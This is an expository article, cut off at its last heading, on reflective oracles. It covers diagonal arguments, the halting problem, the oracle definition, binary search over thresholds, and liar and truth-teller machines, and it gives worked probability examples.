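# Reflective Oracles: Their Definition, Construction and Existence Proof

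## Oracles and the diagonal argument

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that tells a program whether another program outputs 1 with probability above a given threshold, even when both programs use that same device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea so that game theory could treat players as ordinary programs in a computable world. If a program can get a prediction of its own output, it can output something else and make the prediction wrong. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and others used this diagonal argument to show that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. The same argument rules out the obvious designs for an oracle that answers questions about the machines using it.

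### Machines and their code

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine's next step depends only on its current state and the symbol in front of it. A rule therefore has five parts: the current state, the symbol on the square, the symbol to write there, the direction to move, and the next state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. In its first state, the machine prints a 0, moves right and goes to the second state, where it prints a 1, moves right and goes back to the first. Most machines of interest also have a halting state, and their output is whatever is on the tape when they reach it.

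A Turing machine has an unlimited tape and no limit on the number of steps it can take. This is unrealistic, but it makes the negative results stronger, because if no Turing machine can do a task, then no computer that anyone could build can do it either. This assumes that Turing's model captures computation, which most computer scientists accept.

A machine's rules form a finite list, so one can write them as text and turn the text into a number. Turing did this by replacing each letter with a digit. Another machine can then take that number as input. Turing's universal machine uses such input to run any program from its source code. One region of its tape holds the rules of some machine T, and another holds a running record of T's tape, state and position. The universal machine finds the rule that fits the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats.

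Turing also mentioned "choice machines", whose next step may depend on a decision from outside. Replacing that decision with a coin flip gives a probabilistic machine. In the version that Fallenstein and colleagues use, the coin can have any rational probability of heads. Such a machine has a probability of outputting 1, a probability of outputting 0, and possibly some probability of never halting. For example, suppose a machine flips a fair coin until it gets heads, then outputs 1 if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. An endless run of tails is possible but has probability zero, so the machine halts with probability 1.

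### How a program can refer to itself

Many of the arguments below need a program that has access to its own source code. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938, with his recursion theorem, that such programs exist. For any procedure that takes source code as input, some program runs that procedure on its own code. This isn't obvious, since a program that quoted itself in full would seem to have to be longer than itself.

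More exactly, let F be any program with two inputs. Then there is a program N such that, for every input y,

N(y) = F(N, y),

where the N inside the brackets is N's source code. The proof takes three lines once one has a small editing tool. Let S(P, x) be the code that results from taking a two-input program P and fixing its first input as x. Producing S(P, x) is a matter of adding a few instructions to a text, so a program can do it. Now define a new two-input program D by

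D(x, y) = F(S(x, x), y),

and let N = S(D, D). Running N on y means running D with its first input fixed as D's own code, so N(y) = D(D, y) = F(S(D, D), y) = F(N, y).

If F returns its first input, N is a program that prints its own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* derives this and several odder cases, such as a program that adds its own number to whatever it receives. It also cites the logician Robert Soare's remark that the proof is "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails".

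Two programs can also have access to each other's code. Suppose program A must apply F to B's code, and B must apply G to A's code. For any A, B can be S(G, A), which A can compute from its own code. So A only needs access to its own code, which the recursion theorem provides.

### No program decides halting

A program run on a given input either eventually stops or runs forever. The claim is that no single program can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input.

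1. Suppose one did. Call it H. It takes the code x of a program and an input y, always stops, and outputs 1 if program x halts on y and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Use H to build another program, G. On input x, G runs H(x, x), which tells it whether program x halts when it receives its own code. If the answer is 0, G outputs 0 and stops. If the answer is 1, G enters an endless loop.
3. G is a program, so it has a code, g. Run G on g.
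4. If G halts on g, then H(g, g) must have been 0, and since H is always right, G does not halt on g. If G does not halt on g, then H(g, g) must have been 1, and G does halt on g. Either way there is a contradiction, so H does not exist.

The name "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every input, where each cell records whether that program halts on that input. G reverses every entry on the diagonal, where each program is given its own code as input. It therefore differs from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on for every row. This is a contradiction, because G is itself a program and should have a row in the table.

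The obvious way to find out whether a program halts is to run it and watch. This eventually confirms that a halting program halts, but it can never confirm that a program will run forever, because a program that is still running might stop later. Turing's 1936 proof dealt with a slightly different question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. His machines were meant to print the digits of real numbers, so a well-behaved one never stops, and he showed that no machine can identify the ones that keep printing.

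### Adding an oracle

Even when no program can answer every question of some kind, one can ask what would follow from having the answers. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing's 1939 paper, introduced machines with access to an "oracle" for this purpose. In the usual description, the machine has a second, read-only tape containing the correct answer to every question of some fixed kind, and consulting it takes one step. Oracles are used to compare the difficulty of problems, and nobody supposes that such a tape could exist in a physical computer.

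The machine's code contains instructions to consult the oracle but not the oracle's answers, so the same code can run with any oracle and may behave differently with each.

A machine with a halting oracle can determine with a single lookup whether an ordinary program halts on a given input, a problem that no ordinary program can solve in general. This lets the machine predict any ordinary machine completely. If the program halts, the machine can safely run it to the end and read off the output. Otherwise, the lookup shows that the program will run forever.

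But the halting oracle's list covers only ordinary programs, and the new machine isn't one. The same argument shows that no machine with the halting oracle can decide which machines *with the halting oracle* halt. Suppose some machine H could. Then we could build G as before, with G using the oracle whenever H needs it, so that G halts on a code x exactly when program x, run with the oracle, does not halt on x. G is itself a program that uses the oracle, so it has a code g. On input g, G halts exactly when it doesn't, which is a contradiction.

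That argument works for any fixed list of answers on the second tape, including those of the halting oracle or a stronger oracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that, for any set A, the halting problem for machines with oracle A is not computable with oracle A. So no oracle of Turing's kind can have on its tape the answers to the halting problem for the machines that use it, because a machine could then compute those answers by looking them up.

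### The hierarchy, and where it breaks down

The standard response is to accept this limit and build a hierarchy of oracles. Ordinary machines sit at level 0. Machines at level 1 have an oracle for the halting of level-0 machines, machines at level 2 have an oracle for the halting of level-1 machines, and so on without end. Each level is strictly stronger than the one below. A level-1 machine can decide whether a program halts on a given input, but deciding whether it halts on *every* input takes a level-2 machine. Combining all these oracles into one doesn't remove the limit, because the combined oracle is still a fixed list and the diagonal argument applies to it too.

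The hierarchy is free of contradiction because no oracle in it has to answer questions about the machines that consult it. This works for classifying problems by difficulty, but not when two machines have to predict each other. To predict whatever the other might do, each machine would need to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar; if they differ, the second player does. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and memory, and each has the other's source code and full knowledge of the state of the world. One might therefore expect each to predict the other's choice and respond as well as possible.

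Suppose each program correctly predicts the other's choice and acts on that prediction. If the first program plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. The first then predicts tails and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. If the first program plays tails, the second plays heads, so the first must play heads, which is again a contradiction. No pair of choices therefore allows both programs to predict correctly and act on their predictions. This is the diagonal argument spread over two programs, one of which tries to copy the other while the other tries to do the opposite.

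Suppose each program tries to predict the other by running its code. The first runs the second's code, which runs the first's, and so on without end. No copy ever returns an answer, so neither player makes a choice. Either program could give up after a million steps, but it would then have to guess the other's choice. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, argued that a universal machine can run any opponent's program but cannot predict its opponents perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

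A halting oracle doesn't solve the players' problem. If only the second player has one, it can look up whether the first player's program halts, run it if it does, and play the opposite. The first player then loses because it is the weaker machine. If both have the oracle, each faces an opponent whose behaviour the oracle doesn't cover. Moving both players up to level 2 or level 50 doesn't help, because they are still on the same level.

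### Mixed strategies

Game theorists have long analyzed Matching Pennies without paradox by letting players use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the available actions. A Nash equilibrium assigns each player a strategy, mixed or not, such that no player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

Matching Pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Suppose the second player plays heads with probability q. The first player then wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. If q were above 1/2, the first player would always play heads, so the second would do best by always playing tails, which would make q equal to 0, a contradiction. A q below 1/2 fails in the same way. So q must be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives the first player a probability of 1/2 too. Each player is then indifferent between heads and tails, so both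 can flip a fair coin and know each other's strategy without contradiction. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium when players can randomize.

Probabilities seem to be the way out, but game theory stipulates them. It starts from an explicit list of players and treats their strategies as given, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues want the players to be ordinary parts of the world, like rocks. Giving each program a coin to flip is not enough either. To respond well, a program needs to know whether its opponent plays heads with probability above or below 1/2, and if it tries to find this out by running the opponent many times, it falls into the same endless nesting as before.

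Each player needs a device that answers questions about the opponent's probabilities without running the opponent. Since both players use the device, it must answer questions about machines that consult it. Turing's oracles give the same answer every time a machine asks the same question, and no such oracle can decide halting for all the machines that consult it. This leaves open whether an oracle could answer questions about the machines that use it if some of its answers were random.

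## What a reflective oracle answers

The idea is older than the 2015 paper. In November 2014 Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted a set-theoretic version on a research forum in *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014). Paul Christiano commented that he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed a similar idea using Turing machines in March 2013. Christiano and Jessica Taylor had worked it out that April, after a MIRI workshop. He remembered this only vaguely and found it again in his emails. Fallenstein switched to Turing machines and revised the definition over several posts, which Taylor listed in order in *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015). Fallenstein and colleagues also published a five-page version of the 2015 paper in the proceedings of a logic conference.

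### The definition

From here on, a machine is a probabilistic Turing machine that can consult an oracle. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is the code of a machine and the threshold p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The query stands for the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle returns a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Since the bit may be random, an oracle is defined as a function O that assigns to each query (M, p) the probability O(M, p) that the bit is 1. The answer is always yes if O(M, p) = 1 and always no if O(M, p) = 0. If O(M, p) = 1/2, the oracle in effect flips a fair coin. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) specifies that each call uses fresh randomness, so two calls on the same query can return different bits, although O(M, p) stays the same.

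So far O can be any such function. An oracle that always answers 0 qualifies, though it is useless. To pick out the oracles whose answers are correct, write P(M^O = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when M's own calls go to O. Suppose M halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues then require, for every threshold p:

- if P(M^O = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1;
- if P(M^O = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0.

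When the probability equals p, the query is borderline and the definition requires nothing. O(M, p) can be 0, 1 or anything in between. An oracle that meets both conditions for all such machines and thresholds is reflective. (Machines that may run forever need a slightly more general rule.)

An answer of 1 means that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p. If the probability is exactly p, both statements are true, so either answer is correct.

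Some later papers add a third part to the query, an input x for the machine. This adds no power, because one can build the input into the machine's code. The early post *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version with the reverse convention, in which the answer is 1 when the threshold exceeds the probability.

The definition is unusual because M may call O, as the superscript in P(M^O = 1) indicates. M's probability of outputting 1 can therefore depend on O's answers, including its answers about M, so one can't work out all the probabilities first and then define O to report them. The two conditions let one check a complete table of answers, but they don't give a method for finding a table that passes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) call the definition a "self-consistency constraint" in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. The existence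 of an oracle that satisfies this constraint is a nontrivial theorem.

### A machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3

Let M flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, then output 1 for heads and 0 for tails. M never calls the oracle, so it outputs 1 with probability 0.3 whatever the oracle does.

Suppose a machine M outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise outputs 0. Every reflective oracle always answers 1 to the query (M, 0.2), because 0.3 is greater than 0.2, and always answers 0 to (M, 0.5), because 0.3 is less than 0.5. The query (M, 0.3) is borderline. One reflective oracle might always answer 1 there, and another might answer 1 with probability 0.7.

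With the second of these oracles, a thousand calls on (M, 0.3) would return about 700 ones. The oracle compares M's probability of outputting 1 with the threshold and may randomize only when the two are equal. A random answer is therefore not a sample of M's behaviour, and the frequency of ones is unrelated to how often M outputs 1. A machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/√2 has no borderline query, because no rational threshold equals that number, so the definition determines every answer about it.

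Suppose a second machine, N, calls the oracle on (M, 0.2) and outputs the answer. An oracle that always answers 0 is wrong about (M, 0.2) but right about (N, 0.5), because N always outputs 0 with this oracle. If we change the first answer to 1, N always outputs 1, so the answer to (N, 0.5) becomes wrong. Changing that answer to 1 as well makes both correct, since M doesn't depend on N. If M did depend on N, the second change could make the first answer wrong again.

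A third machine could call the oracle on (M, 0.3) and output the answer. It outputs 1 with probability O(M, 0.3), which one reflective oracle may set at 0.7 and another at 0. Both oracles are correct about this machine, because it behaves differently with each. So there are many reflective oracles, and for some machines the probability of outputting 1 depends on which oracle they call.

### Finding the probability by binary search

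One answer gives one bit, but a machine can use earlier answers to choose its next threshold. To estimate M's probability of outputting 1, it starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the midpoint. It keeps the upper half if the answer is 1 and the lower half if the answer is 0, then repeats with the half it kept. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the first five calls go as follows.

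| Call | Threshold | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 9/32 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Each call halves the interval, so after n calls its length is 2^−n and any point in it is within 2^−n of the true probability. The error is below one in a thousand after ten calls and below one in a million after twenty.

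One could also estimate the probability by running M many times and counting the 1s. For this M, it would take about 220,000 runs to bring the typical error down to what ten oracle calls guarantee. Worse, if M's code runs the machine that is estimating M's probability, neither ever finishes, as in Matching Pennies. The binary search only passes M's code to the oracle, without ever running M.

The search above never makes a borderline query, because its thresholds are all fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, and 0.3 isn't one of these. For a fair coin, the first threshold, 1/2, equals the probability, so that query is borderline. If the oracle answers 1, the search keeps the interval from 1/2 to 1. It then queries 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, all of which are above 1/2, so every answer is 0 and the upper end falls towards 1/2. If the first answer is 0 instead, the search keeps the interval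 from 0 to 1/2, and the queries at 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on all return 1, so the lower end rises towards 1/2. Two searches may report different intervals, but 1/2 is an endpoint of both.

The same reasoning covers every machine that halts with probability 1. The true probability is at least the threshold after a 1 and at most the threshold after a 0, so the half the search keeps always contains it, even after a random answer. No search queries the same threshold twice, so at most one of its answers can be random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this search to prove that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute such probabilities to any precision. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about convergence.

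A machine can even imitate M exactly without running it. Wyeth and colleagues give pseudocode for this, and a slightly simpler version works for machines that halt. The imitating machine picks a random number u between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. Each digit halves the interval that contains u, and each oracle call halves the interval that contains M's probability of outputting 1. The machine continues while the two intervals are the same. As soon as they differ, it outputs 1 if u's interval is the lower one and 0 if it is the higher one. It therefore outputs 1 exactly when u falls below M's probability, which makes it output 1 as often as M does. The intervals still coincide after k rounds with probability 2^−k, so the procedure needs two oracle calls on average.

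### Other questions in the same form

Queries are only about the probability of a 1, but a little programming turns many other questions into queries of this kind. Suppose one wants to know which of two machines, A and B, is more likely to output 1. Build a machine that flips a fair coin. On heads it runs A and outputs the result; on tails it runs B and outputs the opposite of the result. If A and B output 1 with probabilities a and b, the new machine does so with probability

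a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2.

The new probability is above 1/2 exactly when a is greater than b, so one query at threshold 1/2 is enough to compare them. For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.25, the new probability is 0.525 and the oracle must answer 1. Fallenstein and colleagues use essentially this construction to let a program choose the action with the higher expected payoff from two options. If the payoffs are equal, the query is borderline, and the program takes a best action whichever answer the oracle gives.

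To handle outputs longer than one bit, Fallenstein extended the oracle in January 2015 to questions about whether a machine's output begins with a given string of bits. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* then explained why the extension was unnecessary. The machine can instead take the bits produced so far as input and output only the next one. The probability that the output begins with 101 is then the probability of a 1 at the start, times the probability of a 0 after 1, times the probability of a 1 after 10. Binary search approximates each factor.

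### What the answers never settle

No finite sequence of calls is guaranteed to show whether a machine's probability of outputting 1 equals a threshold. At threshold 1/2, a reflective oracle must answer 1 for a machine with probability 0.5000001, and it may also answer 1 every time for a machine with probability exactly 1/2. Querying more thresholds doesn't help, because after any finite number of calls, some probabilities slightly above 1/2 still fit all the answers.

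Repeated calls can reveal equality only by returning both a 0 and a 1 for the same query. Such a query must be borderline, since the answers to all other queries are certain. But the definition allows the oracle to randomize on borderline queries without requiring it to, so an unbroken run of 1s is compatible with both equality and inequality.

The diagonal argument shows that this gap is unavoidable. If a machine with some oracle could always determine whether a machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0, another machine could run this test on its own code and output 1 exactly when the test result is that the probability is 0, so the test would be wrong about that machine.

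The missing information is also what one would need to solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine K flips a fair coin until it comes up heads, runs an ordinary program x for as many steps as there were flips, and outputs 1 if x has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. K halts with probability 1. If x halts after t steps, K outputs 1 with probability 2^−(t−1), which is greater than 0, so the oracle must answer 1 to the query (K, 0). If x never halts, K outputs 1 with probability 0, so the query is borderline and the oracle may answer 1 here too. More generally, Leike and colleagues prove that there is no machine that, for every program and with every reflective oracle, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if the program halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't.

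Fallenstein's set-theoretic version of 2014 helps explain why equality is the exception. In that version, a device took two statements that can't both be true and returned 0 if the first was true, 1 if the second was true, and either answer if neither was. Fallenstein allowed only statements that, when true, stay true if the device's own answers change by a small enough amount. "M outputs 1 with probability greater than p" is such a statement, at least if M halts with every oracle, because small changes in the answers then cause only small changes in M's behaviour. The same goes for "less than p", but "exactly p" can become false after even the slightest change.

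### Christiano's approximation version

In Christiano's 2014 comment, a machine would give the oracle the code of a machine M and a whole number n, with no threshold. If M halts with probability 1, the oracle would return a rational number within 1/n of M's probability of outputting 1. This number could be random. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and n = 1000, one call might return 0.2994 and the next 0.3007.

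The comparison oracle can also approximate M's probability, although each answer is a single bit, since ten steps of binary search give an error below 1/1000. Using approximations to find out whether the probability is above p is harder. A machine can call the approximating oracle with larger and larger n until the returned number is more than 1/n away from p. If the probability is 0.3 and p is 0.29, n = 1000 is enough, but if p is also 0.3, the returned number is never more than 1/n away and the procedure runs forever.

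A machine could instead stop at some fixed n and act on whether the returned number is above p, but it might then be wrong whenever the true probability is within 1/n of p. The comparison oracle returns a bit after one call, even when the true probability equals p, and the bit is correct whenever the two differ, however slightly.

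## Self-contradicting machines and random answers

The diagonal argument uses a program that finds out what it will do and then does the opposite. With an oracle, such a program takes one line. Let M be the machine that calls the oracle on the query (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

On the right-hand side, O(M, 1/2) stands for the bit that one call returns. M can put its own code into the query because of the recursion theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues present this machine as a version of the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false", so it can be called the liar machine.

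### Solving the liar machine

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, 1/2). M outputs 1 when the answer is 0, which happens with probability 1 − x. M makes one call and halts, so the two conditions for a reflective oracle apply to it. There are three cases.

- Suppose x is below 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 1. That makes x equal to 1, a contradiction.
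- Suppose x is above 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 0. That makes x equal to 0, again a contradiction.
- Suppose x is exactly 1/2. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1/2, the query is borderline, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, including 1/2.

So x must be 1/2 for every reflective oracle, as Leike and colleagues point out. The query about a machine that flips a fair coin is also borderline at 1/2, but in that case x can take any value because the coin doesn't depend on the oracle. The liar machine's query is borderline only if x is 1/2.

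The same reasoning works for any threshold p. Let M output the opposite of the oracle's answer to (M, p), so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above p, the oracle would always answer 1, and 1 − x would be 0, which is not above p. If 1 − x were below p, the oracle would always answer 0, and 1 − x would be 1, which is not below p. Hence 1 − x = p, so the machine outputs 1 with probability p and the oracle answers 1 with probability 1 − p. For p = 0.3, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. The machine's code contains no coin flip, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

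At any threshold other than 1/2, a query about the original liar machine has a certain answer, such as 1 at 0.49 and 0 at 0.51. Changing the threshold in the machine's code to 0.49 does not let it contradict a certain answer, because the edited program is a different machine. The new machine outputs 1 with probability 0.49, so its query is borderline again.

A machine can also supply the randomness itself. Suppose it flips a fair coin to choose between the thresholds 1/3 and 2/3, queries the oracle about its own code at the chosen threshold, and outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle can then always answer 1 at 1/3 and 0 at 2/3. The machine outputs 0 when the coin selects 1/3 and 1 when it selects 2/3, so it outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and both answers are correct without any randomness in the oracle.

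Matching Pennies splits the liar machine into two programs. An output of 1 means heads. The first player wins by matching, so it plays A = O(B, 1/2), and the second wins by differing, so it plays B = 1 − O(A, 1/2). If B played heads with probability above 1/2, A would always play heads, so B would always play tails. If B played heads with probability below 1/2, A would always play tails, so B would always play heads. Both cases are contradictory, so B plays heads with probability 1/2, and the same argument gives 1/2 for A. Each program acts on a correct answer about the other, which would be impossible if both were deterministic.

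### Why the oracle needs both randomness and freedom

Taking away either the random answers or the freedom at equality brings the contradiction back.

A deterministic oracle has x = 0 or x = 1 on every query. If x = 0, the liar machine always outputs 1, so the answer 0 is wrong. If x = 1, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer 1 is wrong. The oracle may give either answer when the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, but here that probability is either 0 or 1.

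Allowing random answers does not remove the contradiction if the oracle must answer 0 when the probability equals p. The liar machine with threshold 1/2 rules out every x except 1/2, and at x = 1/2 this rule requires x = 0. The rule seems the more natural one because the query asks whether the probability is *greater* than p. Requiring the answer 1 at equality fails for the same reason. Requiring a fair coin flip would work for the liar machine with threshold 1/2 but not for the one with threshold 1/3, which needs the oracle to answer 1 with probability 2/3.

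Adding a third answer, "equal", instead would not remove the contradiction, even if the oracle had to return it whenever the probability equals the threshold. A machine could query itself at 1/2, output 0 if the answer is "greater", and output 1 if the answer is "less" or "equal". If its probability of outputting 1 were 1/2, the answer would always be "equal" and the machine would always output 1. If the probability were above or below 1/2, the machine would contradict the oracle's answer, as the original liar does.

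An oracle that reports exact probabilities fails too. Suppose a device E returned the exact probability that a machine outputs 1, and let L output 1 if E(L) is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. E must return the same number every time, so L must always give the same output. If L always outputs 1, then E(L) = 1 and L outputs 0. If L always outputs 0, then E(L) = 0 and L outputs 1. According to Wyeth and colleagues, a reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it can randomise at equality, so no machine can determine the probability exactly and the diagonal argument fails.

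Christiano's approximating oracle can instead randomize the number it returns. Suppose L queries the oracle for the probability that L outputs 1, to within 1/100, then outputs 1 if the returned number is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The oracle can return 0.495 half the time and 0.505 the other half. L then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and both numbers are within 1/100 of that.

### Calling the oracle more than once

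Since separate calls are independent, a machine that repeats a query can behave in ways that a single call doesn't allow. Let M call the oracle on (M, 1/2) twice and output 0 only if both answers are 1. Both answers are 1 with probability x², so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². If this were above 1/2, x would have to be 1 and M would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, x would have to be 0 and M would always output 1. So 1 − x² = 1/2, which gives

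x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

This number is irrational, so a reflective oracle's answer probabilities can't all be rational, even though every threshold is rational and the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is 1/2. The answer probability for a borderline query also can't depend only on the threshold. The one-call and two-call machines both use threshold 1/2, but the one-call machine requires x = 1/2 and the two-call machine requires x = 1/√2.

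The oracle can remain consistent even when a machine calls it repeatedly to detect randomisation. If a machine receives both a 0 and a 1 for the same query about itself, its probability of outputting 1 must equal the threshold. It could then make this false by outputting 1 for certain. Let M make 100 calls on (M, 1/2), output 1 if any answer is 0, and output 0 otherwise. If each call returns 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x^100. This must equal 1/2, so x is 2^(−1/100), or about 0.993, and half of all runs of 100 calls contain no 0. With 1,000 calls, x rises to about 0.9993 and the chance of receiving only 1s is still one half.

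A majority vote fails in another way. Suppose M makes 1,001 calls and outputs the opposite of the more common answer. At x = 0.45 it outputs 1 with probability above 0.999, and at x = 0.55 with probability below 0.001. At x = 1/2 the majority is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so x = 1/2 is the consistent value.

These examples illustrate a general argument. With the oracle's answers to all other queries fixed, let f(x) be the probability that M outputs 1 when the oracle answers 1 to (M, p) with probability x. If f(1) is at least p, then x = 1 is consistent. If f(0) is at most p, then x = 0 is consistent. Otherwise f(0) > p > f(1), so if f is continuous, it equals p at some x between 0 and 1, and that x is consistent.

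A programmer who wants to defeat the oracle therefore needs f to jump across p. This is impossible for a machine that makes a limited number of calls. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that one can list every possible sequence of answers and write the probability as a polynomial in the answer probabilities, as with 1 − x² above, and polynomials are continuous.

f still has no jumps when the limit on calls is removed, as long as M halts with probability 1 for every x. The probability that M outputs 1 within t steps is a polynomial in x and a lower bound on f(x). One minus the probability that M outputs 0 within t steps is also a polynomial in x, and an upper bound on f(x). At any given x, the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero as t grows, because M halts with probability 1. Once t is fixed large enough to make the gap small at that x, a small change in x moves both bounds only slightly.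 Since f stays between them, it also changes only slightly.

The function f can jump only if M can run forever. Suppose M repeats the query (M, 1/2) until the answer is 0, and then outputs 1. If x is below 1, M eventually receives a 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1. The oracle should then always answer 1, so x can't be below 1. If x = 1, M never receives a 0 and never halts. So f jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1, but M doesn't contradict the oracle because it produces no output there.

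A machine can accurately estimate its own probability of outputting 1 by binary search, but it cannot use the estimate to create a contradiction. Suppose M runs ten steps of the search on its own code and outputs 1 if the final interval lies below 1/2, and 0 if it lies above. The first query, at 1/2, determines which side the interval is on, so M behaves like the liar machine, and the other nine calls do not affect its output. The final interval has length 1/1024 and has 1/2 as an endpoint, so it contains M's true probability of outputting 1, which is 1/2. M's output depends only on the oracle's random answer to the first query.

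The remaining idea is to calculate the oracle's answer probability instead of calling the oracle. Suppose an ordinary deterministic procedure could calculate O(M, 1/2) to within 1/3 for every machine M. Let M apply this procedure to its own code, output 0 if the result is above 1/2, and output 1 otherwise. M is deterministic and always halts, so it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and O(M, 1/2) must therefore be 0 or 1. An estimate within 1/3 distinguishes these values, so M always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. This contradiction shows that no such procedure exists. Leike and colleagues use this construction in their proof about halting, and remark that a similar argument shows that reflective oracles are not computable.

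### The truth-teller

Self-reference can also leave the oracle's answer undetermined. Let T be the machine that calls the oracle on (T, 1/2) and outputs its answer, and let x be the probability that T outputs 1.

| Value of x | T's probability of outputting 1 | Value the definition requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | Below 1/2 | 0 | No |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Any | Yes |
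| Between 1/2 and 1 | Above 1/2 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

There are three solutions. A reflective oracle may always answer 0, always answer 1, or flip a fair coin. In each case, the oracle is correct about the behaviour that its own answers produce. The same puzzle turns up in logic, for example in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, which looks at sentences that assert their own truth or probable truth.

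The truth-teller's solution at 1/2 is unstable, unlike the liar machine's. Suppose x were repeatedly adjusted toward the correct answer. If x rose slightly above 1/2, the liar machine's correct answer would become 0, moving x back down, but the truth-teller's would become 1, moving x further up. All three of the truth-teller's solutions still count, because the definition requires only that a complete set of answers be consistent and involves no adjustment process.

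Any machine can determine which of the three solutions its oracle has by making two calls. The query about T at threshold 1/4 returns 0 only if T never outputs 1, and the query at threshold 3/4 returns 1 only if T always outputs 1. Neither query is borderline in any of the three solutions, so the oracle's answers are not random.

Two machines that copy each other, A = O(B, 1/2) and B = O(A, 1/2), behave in the same way. Both can always output 0, both can always output 1, or both can output 1 with probability 1/2. These correspond to the three equilibria of a game in which two players each earn a dollar for making the same choice. When a commenter on the 2014 post asked how the framework handles games with several equilibria, Fallenstein replied that the choice "gets outsourced to the oracle".

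### Open conditions and the boundary between them

Fallenstein's 2014 set-theoretic version, the topological truth predicate, gives a general reason why freedom at the boundary works. An *assignment* θ gives each pair of statements a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the device returns 1 for that pair. The statements use the language of set theory with an extra symbol for θ, so they can be about the device itself.

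A statement is an *open condition* if, whenever an assignment θ makes it true, we can choose finitely many of θ's values and a margin of error such that every assignment matching those values to within the margin also makes it true. For example, "this value of θ is greater than 1/2" is open, but "this value of θ is at least 1/2" is not, because any decrease from exactly 1/2 makes it false.

A query is a pair of open conditions (φ, ψ) that no assignment makes true together. An assignment is *reflective* if, on every query, it has the value 0 when it makes φ true and the value 1 when it makes ψ true.

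To state the liar paradox in this setting, let φ be "θ(φ, ψ) is greater than 1/2" and let ψ be "θ(φ, ψ) is less than 1/2". If φ were true, θ(φ, ψ) would have to be 0, and if ψ were true, it would have to be 1. Each value contradicts the statement that requires it, so θ(φ, ψ) is 1/2 and neither statement is true. Changing φ to "θ(φ, ψ) is at least 1/2" would leave no possible value, but then φ would not be open and the pair would not be a query.

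A boundary exists whenever each of the two statements is true of some assignment. On a straight line from an assignment that makes φ true to one that makes ψ true, there is a first point where φ is no longer true. ψ can't be true there either. Because ψ is an open condition, it would also hold just before that point, where φ is still true, and the two can't both hold. Neither statement is true at that point, so the device may return anything.

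With deterministic answers there is no such path, since each value would have to jump from 0 to 1. "The value is 0" and "the value is 1" would both be open conditions, and together they would cover every case. Random answers allow the values in between, and because the conditions must be open, they leave at least one point on the path uncovered.

A query can still use a stricter form of a statement φ that isn't open. Fallenstein replaces φ with two statements, one true only where φ holds with some margin and the other true only where φ fails with some margin. The statement that the device's value on some pair is exactly 1/2 never holds with any margin, so the device isn't guaranteed to detect it.

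### Tarski's theorem and probabilistic reflection

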